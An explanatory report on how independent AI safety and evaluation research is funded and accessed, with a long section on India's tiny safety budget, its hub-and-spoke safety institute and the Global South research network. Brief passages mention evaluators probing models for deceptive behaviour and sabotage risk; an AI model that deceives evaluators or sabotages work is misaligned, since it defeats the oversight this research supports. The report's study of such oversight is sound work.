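# Funding and institutions for independent AI safety and evaluation research

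## What independent AI safety and evaluation research is and what it needs

Independent AI safety and evaluation research examines how AI systems fail and how to make those failures less frequent or less severe. It is done by people and organizations that no frontier developer employs, owns or directs. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have their own safety teams and publish reports on the risks of their new models. Independent researchers check those reports, run their own tests and work on problems the companies have not addressed. Some accept money or free computing credits from the companies, and people in the field disagree about how independent that leaves them.

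Independence comes in degrees. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation: first-party, which a company does in-house; second-party, which it contracts out; and third-party, which is done by people who have no contract with the company. Many other writers, and the companies themselves, also count contracted outside testers as third parties.

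### Safety, capability, evaluation and reliability

Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. For example, researchers can filter a model's training text to remove pages that would help someone build a biological weapon, then test whether the trained model lacks that knowledge. Capability research is meant to make systems able to do more, such as a new training method that lets a model finish longer programming jobs.

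More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up a shared agenda for safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. It also describes worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf by running code, browsing the web or changing records. A technique that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files makes it both safer and easier to sell. Whether that technique counts as safety or capability research depends largely on what its inventors intended, so any count of "safety papers" is imprecise.

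An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or fails to do. For example, an evaluator might give an agent a set of customer-service requests and count how many refunds it issues correctly.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats the same task or changes it slightly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) ran each task five times and scored the agent's consistency on it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Two agents that both complete 60% of their tasks on average can therefore have very different scores. One that passes the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while one that passes every task three times in five scores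 0.04, and its user can't tell which attempt will work.

The Princeton group also reworded instructions (replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan", for example), made the agents' tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. They define reliability to include recognizing when one is likely to fail, as well as performing consistently when a task is repeated. They report the severity of failures separately. Across 15 models released over about two years, accuracy rose considerably but reliability rose only slightly. The newest models in the study were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so the finding describes the middle of 2026. It rests on two sets of tasks. One was a set of 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, so the group used the remaining 26.

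### Who does the work and what they need

University groups, such as Princeton's, do some of this research, and so do nonprofits. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI agents can complete and has investigated a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents. Several governments run public bodies, often called AI safety institutes, that test advanced models or fund research on them. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Individuals without an institution also probe models, in their own time or on small grants.

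The specialised organisations are small. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the nonprofits and public institutes devoted to testing frontier AI had a few hundred full-time staff in total. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 people and that Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

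Independent AI safety and evaluation research needs salaries, compute, freedom to publish and access to models. Salaries are hard to fund because the same people could work for AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues note that government agencies struggle to match private pay. The scarcest recruits are experts in two fields, such as biologists who also know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities.

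Compute is the processing power used to train or run models. Evaluators rarely train large models, but running models many times also takes a lot of compute. One of the Princeton group's two task sets held 165 tasks. Running each task five times on 15 models takes 12,375 rollouts (complete attempts by an agent at one task), not counting runs with reworded tasks or sabotaged tools. Each rollout can involve many calls to the model, which makes agents far more expensive to test than chatbots.

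Companies, universities and public agencies give away credits and accounts to help with this, but recipients do not always get to use them. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten such programmes in September 2026. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last. In eight or nine (the two AI-assisted readings of the documents differed), it was unclear whether a winner could start the planned work without further permission from the university. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace, but the university's policy required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after the review was requested, the only reply was an automated ticket. This is one case at one university, so it does not show how common the problem is.

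Researchers must be free to test models before they can publish what they find. Longpre and Appel note that companies' terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", terms that, read broadly, cover much ordinary evaluation. They propose a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) had already proposed legal and technical protections of this kind. Ordinary law also leaves gaps. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council warned that existing rules on software security testing may not protect someone who tests a model for bias or toxic output.

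According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators' contracts with developers are usually confidential, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators also know that they may not be invited back after a harsh report.

### Levels of access

What a researcher can learn about an AI system depends on how much access the developer gives them. The shallowest level is the public product, the app or chat window that any customer can use. A researcher can use it to test whether the model gives dangerous medical advice with its safety filters running. But the filters hide what the model could do without them, and usage caps make it hard to collect enough answers for reliable statistics. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds the more basic objection that anyone who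 waits for the public release cannot find a dangerous ability before it.

A programming interface, or API, lets the researcher's own software send the model thousands of requests and record the answers. This is enough to repeat tasks, vary the wording and compare models under equal conditions. Charnock and colleagues call it black-box access because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. Black-box tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because nobody can try every prompt. Some interfaces also give the probability that the model assigned to each word, which helps a tester estimate how often a rare answer would occur without waiting for it to appear. Brundage and colleagues mention practical problems with testing a service that somebody else runs, such as faults that appear only after hours of running and providers that substitute a weaker version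 of the model at busy times without notice.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers can watch the model's internal activity as it answers, search for patterns that go with lying or honesty, and retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Nobody else can alter or withdraw a downloaded copy, so other groups can repeat the experiment on the same model. The main drawback is that open-weight models lag behind the frontier, so a result from an older open model may not hold for a newer closed one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

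The deepest level of access covers internal checkpoints and records. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, and comparing a series of them shows when a behaviour first appeared. Developers also keep versions that have not been trained to refuse requests, which testers can use to find out whether a model is unable to help with a weapon or merely declines to. The records include descriptions of the training data, results of in-house tests, incident reports and minutes of meetings. Outsiders can use them to judge whether the company's public account matches its evidence. For instance, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it presented the evidence clearly for the most part.

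Few outsiders get this much access, and those who do usually have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a newer arrangement, called embedded evaluation, an outside organisation's staff work inside the developer with access to its models, data and people.

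### Why outsiders, and what the developers answer

The usual argument for independent research is that a company has an interest in the results of its own tests. At the Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This can go wrong even when everyone is honest, because the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release work for a firm that is racing to release it. Brundage and colleagues add that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts.

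There is some evidence that outside evaluators catch problems. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the UK and US institutes found safety problems before release, and the developers then fixed them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the sample size and the framing of the questions were too weak to reveal much about overall risk. These cases were chosen because the evaluators found something, so they can't be used to estimate how much outsiders miss.

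A separate argument for independent research concerns the ideas it can contribute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that labs have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and that theoretical work may not fit any single organisation's plans. It also treats outside research as a hedge. If today's dominant methods stop working as models improve, the field will need researchers who never relied on them.

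In the same document, OpenAI argues that some alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) needs frontier models and large amounts of compute, and should be done close to where the models are built. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says that outside assessments complement internal ones but cannot replace them. It argues that internal teams know how the system was developed and that few outside organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. The security concern is legitimate. Charnock and colleagues accept that a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out parts of its secret design, and that a leaked list of ways around its safeguards would help criminals. Guarding against these risks also takes time from staff who may have none to spare.

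The developers' case is stronger on familiarity with a system than on access or security. If a question needs a frontier model, that is a reason to give outsiders access to it, which companies already do on a small scale. The security risk also looks manageable. Charnock and colleagues point to temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, all routine in other industries, though they have no trial showing that these would suffice for AI. Familiarity with how a system was built is much harder to share, and the developers are probably right that an outsider with a week and an API will see less than their own engineers.

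### Financial audit and product testing

Other industries have faced the same difficulty, and Brundage and colleagues draw on several of them. In a financial audit, independent accountants read a company's confidential books and publish an opinion on whether its accounts are sound. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, in which auditors would assess the developer's published safety report instead of its accounts.

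Product testing shows how a market for independent checks can grow. Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, licenses a safety mark that appears on about 22 billion products a year. In the European Union, manufacturers may declare many products safe themselves if they keep the test documents and accept legal responsibility, but an accredited outside body must examine high-risk products. Retailers ask for the paperwork and insurers use it to set prices, so manufacturers have reasons to cooperate even where no inspector visits.

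Oversight in other industries has failed when it lacked independence. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself before two crashes killed 346 people. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing it and about $27 million from advising it, so the firm had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

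The comparison has limits. AI has few agreed standards, unlike accounting, and a developer may change a model the week after it is tested, whereas a customer buys the same kettle that the laboratory tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse when the system changes. Some of the people who wrote the paper also work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason for caution about their recommendation of a larger auditing industry, though not for doubting the Enron figures.

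The Enron case shows why it matters who pays for independent scrutiny. Independent AI research has four main sources of funding, each with its own weakness, and conflict-of-interest rules are meant to limit the worst of these weaknesses.

| Source | Usual form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Budgets of public institutes, research grants, time on public computers | Pay below industry levels; priorities follow politics |
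| Company | Grants, free credits, access to models | The funder may be the subject of the research |
| Philanthropy | Grants to nonprofits, university groups and individuals | Donors choose which topics get money |
| Fees | Payment for a particular assessment | The client can look for a lenient assessor |

A single project often combines several sources of support. The Princeton reliability study received money from the university's own programmes and from two philanthropic funders, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. It also received computing credits from OpenAI and Google, which together made ten of the fifteen models tested. Rabanser and colleagues thank both companies in the paper, and report that reliability had stalled across the whole industry, including at OpenAI and Google.

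## India and the Global South AI Safety Research Network

Independent AI safety researchers in India work in a country whose government spends heavily on AI but sets aside almost none of the money for safety. In October 2026, two and a half years after the cabinet approved the country's AI programme, the national safety institute was still awaiting what an official called its formal constitution.

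### Adoption and the IndiaAI Mission

In a December 2025 paper, the Indian government's Press Information Bureau cited an estimate by the technology trade association NASSCOM that 87% of Indian enterprises were actively using AI. It also cited a survey by the consultancy BCG in which about 26% of companies had reached maturity with AI at scale. Most companies, then, had started using AI but had not built it deeply into their work. Among consumers, India is OpenAI's second-largest market, according to a company vice-president quoted in ThePrint's *What's stopping India from building its AI models?*. These figures show that AI use is widespread but not how fast it has grown, and NASSCOM and OpenAI both gain from enthusiasm about AI.

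The main public programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion, or $1.25 billion) over five years. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave parliament a breakdown of the budget in February 2025, in *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025).

| Component | ₹ crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
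| Compute capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre (Indian-built AI models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills and fellowships | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The "Safe & Trusted AI" allocation is about $2.5 million, a fifth of what the mission set aside for overheads. It comes to about $500,000 a year, less than a hundredth of the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding.

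The mission's largest item pays for subsidised access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. The Press Information Bureau reported a pool of more than 38,000 GPUs, available at ₹65 an hour. At that price, the five-year safety budget would rent about 3.1 million GPU-hours. By July 2026 the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary of a government release by the exam-preparation site Ease My Prep. Safety researchers can also apply for these GPUs and for fellowships, so the 0.2% may understate what they receive.

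### A safety institute made of cells

The India AI Safety Institute belongs to the Safe & Trusted part of the mission, and the ministry's breakdown lists no separate budget for it. If the institute's only funding comes from that part, it has to share the $2.5 million with every safety project the mission supports.

In May 2025, IndiaAI, the division of the IT ministry that runs the mission, invited partners to join the institute under a hub-and-spoke design. The institute is the hub, and each partner is a spoke that sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" on its own premises with its own experts. The hub assigns each cell work that suits its expertise, and can change the assignment as needs change. Universities, research bodies, government agencies, companies and startups could all apply. Together, the cells are to develop tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks),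 write guidelines suited to India, train people and prepare the country for more advanced systems. The mandate does not include powers to inspect or punish anyone.

This design is cheap and quick to start because the cells use existing laboratories, and it draws on expertise across a large country. But unlike its British counterpart, the institute has no large testing staff of its own. Its independence is also open to question, because it answers to the same division that is paying for India's new AI models, and a company that sells AI systems could host one of its cells.

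By October 2026 the mission had 13 safety projects. One of the first eight, at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, a leading public engineering university, studies how to make a trained model forget particular material. Another, at the National Institute of Technology Raipur, studies bias in health-care systems. A third is ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit from Civic Data Labs for auditing algorithms with public participation. *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (Press Information Bureau, 2025) lists the other five. Three of them detect faked video, voices or signatures, one measures gender bias in language models that advise on farming, and one builds a tool for finding security weaknesses in generative AI.

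Most of these projects deal with harms that are already common, such as deepfakes and biased decisions. None of the titles mentions loss of control over AI systems or the use of AI in biological attacks, two risks that worry safety institutes elsewhere. Even if the 13 projects split the entire Safe & Trusted budget equally, each would receive only about $190,000.

It is unclear whether the institute exists. IndiaAI's call for partners described it as established in May 2025, and so did the government release of July 2026. But in October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that more projects would follow the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) had treated the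 institute as something India still lacked. Most likely, it has a mandate and a partnership scheme but not yet a settled organisation.

At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. His university takes part in two of the programme's 13 projects. The farming project is meant to produce a benchmark for gender bias, which would begin to address his complaint.

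### Whether fast adopters do less safety research

The budget shows that the Indian government gives safety a small share of its AI money, but not that Indian researchers neglect the subject or that countries adopting AI quickly do less safety work than others. Testing those claims properly would require calculating what share of each country's AI papers concern safety. India's ranking could depend on whether papers on deepfake detection and bias count as safety research.

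The nearest available evidence is a count of published independent assessments of AI systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) calls the Global South. The paper found fewer than 20 from the past decade, and only 10 to 15 by its strictest definition. Latin American governments alone had at least 234 known algorithms. In the United Kingdom, a 2024 government study identified 524 firms that sell AI assurance, meaning checks that an AI system works as it should.

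India does better than most of these countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three academic audits there and none elsewhere in South Asia. All three tested commercial face or speech services, and none covered a government system. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, which Telangana state uses to link residents' records, but could not get access. It published its method and its human-rights findings instead.

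These figures are a limited test of the premise. Audits are only one kind of evaluation, and much safety research involves no audit. The figures also compare published audits in the Global South with firms in Britain, which are different things. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper comes from the Eticas Foundation, and Eticas conducts such audits and would benefit from more demand for them. The count is good evidence that few outsiders have checked the AI systems in use in these regions, but it leaves open whether fast adopters also publish less safety research as a share of all their AI research.

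Like India, Brazil sets aside a small share of its AI budget for oversight. Its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than 0.5% of this is for oversight and governance. That is at most about $21 million, which is still more than India's sum. Brazil also has one of the few published audits. Eticas examined Robot Laura, a system that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition is likely to worsen, and found gaps in the protection of patients' data. The system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit, which suggests that a development bank can pay for scrutiny that a national plan leaves out.

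Kenya belongs to the international network of government AI institutes, but India does not. Yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no full published audit of a deployed AI system anywhere in Sub-Saharan Africa, so Kenya's membership has not led to such audits. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a safety institute for the whole continent and lists access to advanced compute among the first things it would need. These comparisons cannot show whether countries that adopt AI faster scrutinize it less, because that would require adoption figures collected the same way in every country.

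### Five explanations for the small share

**The government put chips and language models first.** Compute and Indian-built models take 63% of the money in the budget table. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) similarly concluded that in the mission's first year the government had, in practice, concentrated on hardware and, to some extent, on models for Indian languages, and had neglected talent, data and research. By that account, safety was one of several neglected areas. Safety researchers can also use cheap chips, so it would help to know how many of the 9.3 million approved GPU-hours went to safety projects.

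*Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) draws on conversations with people in Indian industry, government and civil society. People involved in negotiating a 29-country declaration on AI in 2023 told Chaudhuri that access to computing infrastructure mattered at least as much as safety and risk, which they saw as the main concern of countries like the United Kingdom and the United States. This is weak evidence, because Chaudhuri described the essay as a set of loose thoughts and did not name the negotiators.

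Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, took a softer line in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), calling safety and security critical priorities and tying safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to compute and data. By October 2026, Shrivastava was asking for India to be included in talks on safety rules so that the United States and China would not settle them alone. A diplomatic preference for compute might help explain why India stayed out of the network of institutes. It explains the domestic budget less well, because a government that argues for chips abroad can still fund safety research at home.

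Chaudhuri also met industry representatives and policymakers who feared another regulator and asked whether a safety institute would add more bureaucracy to a field where several ministries already had views. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued instead that national expertise in testing could help head off burdensome regulation, so industry would probably support an institute. Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, recommended a hub-and-spoke body that would test systems, help set standards and give advice. The government's eventual design has no enforcement powers, which should have eased these concerns.

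The institute has nonetheless been slow to take shape, while other parts of the government have moved towards regulation. In November 2026 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued guidelines for AI security audits that set out four levels of risk. Small firms are not exempt from the requirements for high-risk systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), but the guidelines do not state their legal basis, when they apply or the consequences of ignoring them.

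Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported on 8 October that the IT ministry had also promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The ministry missed that date and cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Since the government is drafting rules, even slowly, fear of regulation is probably not its main reason for holding back an advisory institute. That fear may have mattered more in 2024, when Chaudhuri was writing.

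Research money is scarce in general. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, called funding the biggest constraint on AI research in India. He told ThePrint that by the time he had learned how to build a good model, he would have used up his laboratory's GPU credits for the month. Students whose work needs a lot of computing power have to find partners abroad. A related problem is that researchers leave. According to Suri, nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, but by 2022 almost 20% were staying.

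Scarcity can explain why India does little safety research in total, but not why safety gets only 0.2% of a billion-dollar programme, because a general shortage would limit every kind of research alike. Ravindran was also talking about building models, which usually takes far more compute than testing them.

**India has no frontier developer of its own.** Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports that IT ministry sources said in September 2026 that India was "not at the frontier end" and so had no reason to pause its research. They said India wanted applications and models that work for its people, and that the worrying systems were being built elsewhere. If officials see frontier risk as a foreign problem, they have less reason to pay researchers to study it.

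The lack of a domestic developer also limits access. Researchers in London or San Francisco can more easily meet the companies' staff and negotiate access to unreleased models. A foreign company's office in India does not necessarily provide the same access. Anthropic's planned laboratory there, for example, is meant to apply AI to public services and scientific research, and its first projects could include government portals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026).

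India's lack of a frontier developer is a real obstacle to testing models before their release, but a much smaller one to other AI safety research. Indian researchers can download open-weight models and study them in detail, and none of the 13 funded projects obviously needs a developer's internal records. Singapore has no frontier developer either, but it has a government AI safety institute and hosted the meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus.

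The response to the mission's second call for safety projects is the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. More than 400 groups applied and five won. The mission's call for Indian-built AI models drew just over 500 proposals and supported 12 startups in its first two phases, according to the Press Information Bureau in February 2026. Interest in safety work was close to interest in building models, at least as measured by applications. Many groups evidently believed they could do useful work with the equipment and access they had.

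This points to a shortage of money for safety in particular, though the number of applications is not a measure of their quality. Outsiders could check the quality if IndiaAI published the reviewers' scores. If many strong proposals were rejected, that would confirm that the safety budget is the bottleneck. If most of the rejected proposals were weak, the shortage of skilled researchers that Suri describes would be the better explanation. If reviewers rejected good ideas because the applicants could not get access to the models, the lack of a frontier developer would matter more than it now seems to.

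Another explanation, from Galdon Clavell and Magaard, is that auditing expertise grows where someone pays for it, and that no major funder of AI in the Global South makes independent evaluation a condition of its money. At the launch of the Global South network, Amir Banifatemi of the IT services company Cognizant made a similar point about business: "there is no penalty of not being safe". That would explain why private money has not made up for the small public budget.

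### The Global South network

On 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, five organisations launched a research network to test AI where people in poorer countries use it. The session's title used the name Global South AI Safety Research Network, but the founders call it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation; the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, which Ravindran heads; the Global Center for AI Governance; ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute; and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the launch.

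Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Civil society groups could fill part of the gap, in her view, because they work close to the clinics, schools and offices where AI is in use and can notice failures that laboratory tests miss. She announced five projects for the network's first year:

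- **Multilingual benchmarks**, with the Collective Intelligence Project and other partners, to measure how well models work in languages other than English.
- **Gender safety**, a classification of the ways AI can harm people because of their gender, as the basis for a better database of incidents.
- **Procurement**, to help governments use the results of evaluations when they buy AI systems.
- **Evaluation methods** suited to the concerns and resources of the Global South, with ITS Rio. This work includes AI's effects on jobs.
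- **Health systems**, a study of whether existing generative AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

The procurement project may have the most practical effect, because a health ministry can refuse to buy a system that has not passed a test, while none of these organisations can compel a company to submit to one. Aneja described public purchasing as a way for governments to shape the market.

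Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission told the audience that his team had begun discussing the idea with Aneja some months before. He hoped the network would help put into practice the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, announced at the same summit, in which AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual benchmarks.

Official backing brings contacts and attention but creates a possible conflict of interest. Digital Futures Lab and IIT Madras each take part in a project funded by the mission, and the network may one day evaluate systems that the government has bought or funded. There is no sign that this funding has influenced the network's work. Publishing the terms of each grant would reduce the risk.

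The network's finances are unclear. Digital Watch's summary mentions commitments by Microsoft and others to invest in infrastructure and share data, but gives no budget. It is also unclear what the five projects have produced since the launch. Ten months is a short time to build a multilingual benchmark, so the lack of visible results by December 2026 is weak evidence about the quality of the work.

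Ravindran, one of the founders, warned at the launch that several safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. He wanted them to coordinate and to choose problems that need researchers in more than one country. In a session the same day, a speaker announced a further Indian project, an "AI safety commons" of shared evaluation resources due within one or two years, and described a scheme for classifying AI incidents in India, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026).

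### What tests made elsewhere miss

The network argues for its own benchmarks on the grounds that a model can score well on existing ones and still fail in Hindi or Swahili. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) explains one reason. Organisations in the Global South often use models unmodified, with safety filters that the models' makers designed in English and tested in widely used languages. Many users write in languages with little training text, or mix two languages in one sentence, as speakers of Hindi and English often do. A filter that recognises a dangerous request in English may not recognise it in a mixture of Hindi and English, and an English test cannot reveal the problem.

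Translating the test solves only part of this problem. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a local expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking, which translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss that the woman may need medical care at once. A translated English test might not catch this failure, because the translator may choose a textbook phrase that patients seldom use.

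Tests can also leave out the social divisions that matter in a country. *Astra* (2026), a classification of AI risks for India, argues that global safety frameworks give too little weight to caste, religion and geography. A bias test written for the United States might compare a model's treatment of Black and white job applicants. An Indian employer would also need to know whether the model gives lower scores to applicants whose surnames suggest a particular caste.

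Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three academic audits in India that measured failures of this kind. All three adapted *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis services, by running commercial services on Indian faces or speech. In each audit, the services performed much worse than they had on Western benchmarks. The speech audit also showed that badly labelled test data can distort the result, so new benchmarks need careful checking too. A speaker at the New Delhi summit described a wider problem, saying that language models trained mainly on Western data fail 20–30% of biological-safety benchmarks relevant to Southeast Asia. The speaker gave no source, so the figure is at best a rough indication.

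Some failures occur outside the model. By law, the city of Buenos Aires could use its face-recognition system only to search for people on a list of fugitives. After civil society groups sued, court-ordered technical examinations in 2022 found that users had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. Finding these searches required examining records of the system's use, because accuracy tests in any language would not have revealed them.

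Checks like these take a lot of work, and many languages need them. India has 22 official languages, and Africa has more than 2,000 documented ones. The Masakhane African Language Hub, one of the larger efforts to support African languages, is working on 50. At the launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how careful evaluation led by local communities could extend to thousands of languages and be repeated as models change. Nobody there had a full answer. Starting with the uses where errors do the most harm, such as maternal health, would at least make the task smaller.

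### The network of government institutes and the Astralis call

Governments also have a network for AI evaluation. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its listed members in July 2026 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India was not listed, although it had signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and a ministerial statement at the second, in Seoul. At the launch of the Global South network in New Delhi, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said his country was the government network's only member from the Global South, though Galdon Clavell and Magaard also count Singapore.

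India loses some influence over how governments agree to test AI by staying outside, but its researchers still have access to the results. The list appears in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a free guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that advises independent evaluators on tests a computer can run and mark. It explains how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full abilities and check an automatic marker against human judgement. It acknowledges that such evaluators often have little money, but leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice.

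However, the guide covers only how to use existing tests, not how to build the new ones that the Global South network most needs. Galdon Clavell and Magaard make a broader criticism of the government institutes, which they say concentrate on the dangers of frontier models and have no mandate to examine the welfare, hiring or policing systems already in use. Wealthy countries have other bodies that examine some of those systems, but most of the Global South does not. If that is right, India would gain less from joining than the long debate about it suggests.

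Philanthropy could make a difference quickly because public funding is so small. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation, with the funder Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how "middle powers", influential countries other than the United States and China, can help make advanced AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* lists independent evaluation among the roles such countries could play. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and a single grant at the top of that range would nearly match the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year allocation for safety.

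It is uncertain how much of this money will reach the Global South. The foundation's examples of middle powers are the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. It says the list is not fixed, so applicants from India, Brazil or Kenya could make a case for inclusion. The call also concerns AI powerful enough to transform economies and shift the balance of power between states, which is a very different problem from a chatbot misunderstanding a woman in labour. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and the foundation expected to decide on each within eight weeks, which puts the last decisions in mid-December.

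## A count of 521 safety publications: how much compute and model access the work needs

India's small safety budget would be less of a handicap if safety research needed little compute. There is a simple argument that it needs little, and the saving is easy to estimate. It is harder to tell whether the work also needs access to the most capable models, which researchers often cannot buy at any price.

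### The low-compute argument

Building a stronger model usually starts with pre-training, in which a company trains the model from scratch on an enormous amount of text. Much safety research skips this step because it studies models that others have already trained. Researchers can query a model and examine its answers, record its internal activity, or retrain it briefly on a small set of examples to see what changes. These methods cost far less than the original training, so a university group can study a model it could not afford to build.

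As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Running a finished model therefore takes about a third as much compute per token as training it.

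Suppose a safety researcher retrains a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of examples:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

A company that trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens needs far more:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The company's training run takes 15 million times as much compute as the researcher's. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, give the speed of an A100, a chip common in universities, as 310 trillion operations a second. At that speed the retraining would take 23 minutes on one chip. They also found that unoptimised training takes about six times as long as such estimates suggest, so a little over two hours is more realistic. The company's run would take 5.6 million chip-hours even at full speed. At India's subsidised GPU price, the country's five-year safety budget could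 not pay for the company's run, though it would cover the retraining more than a million times over.

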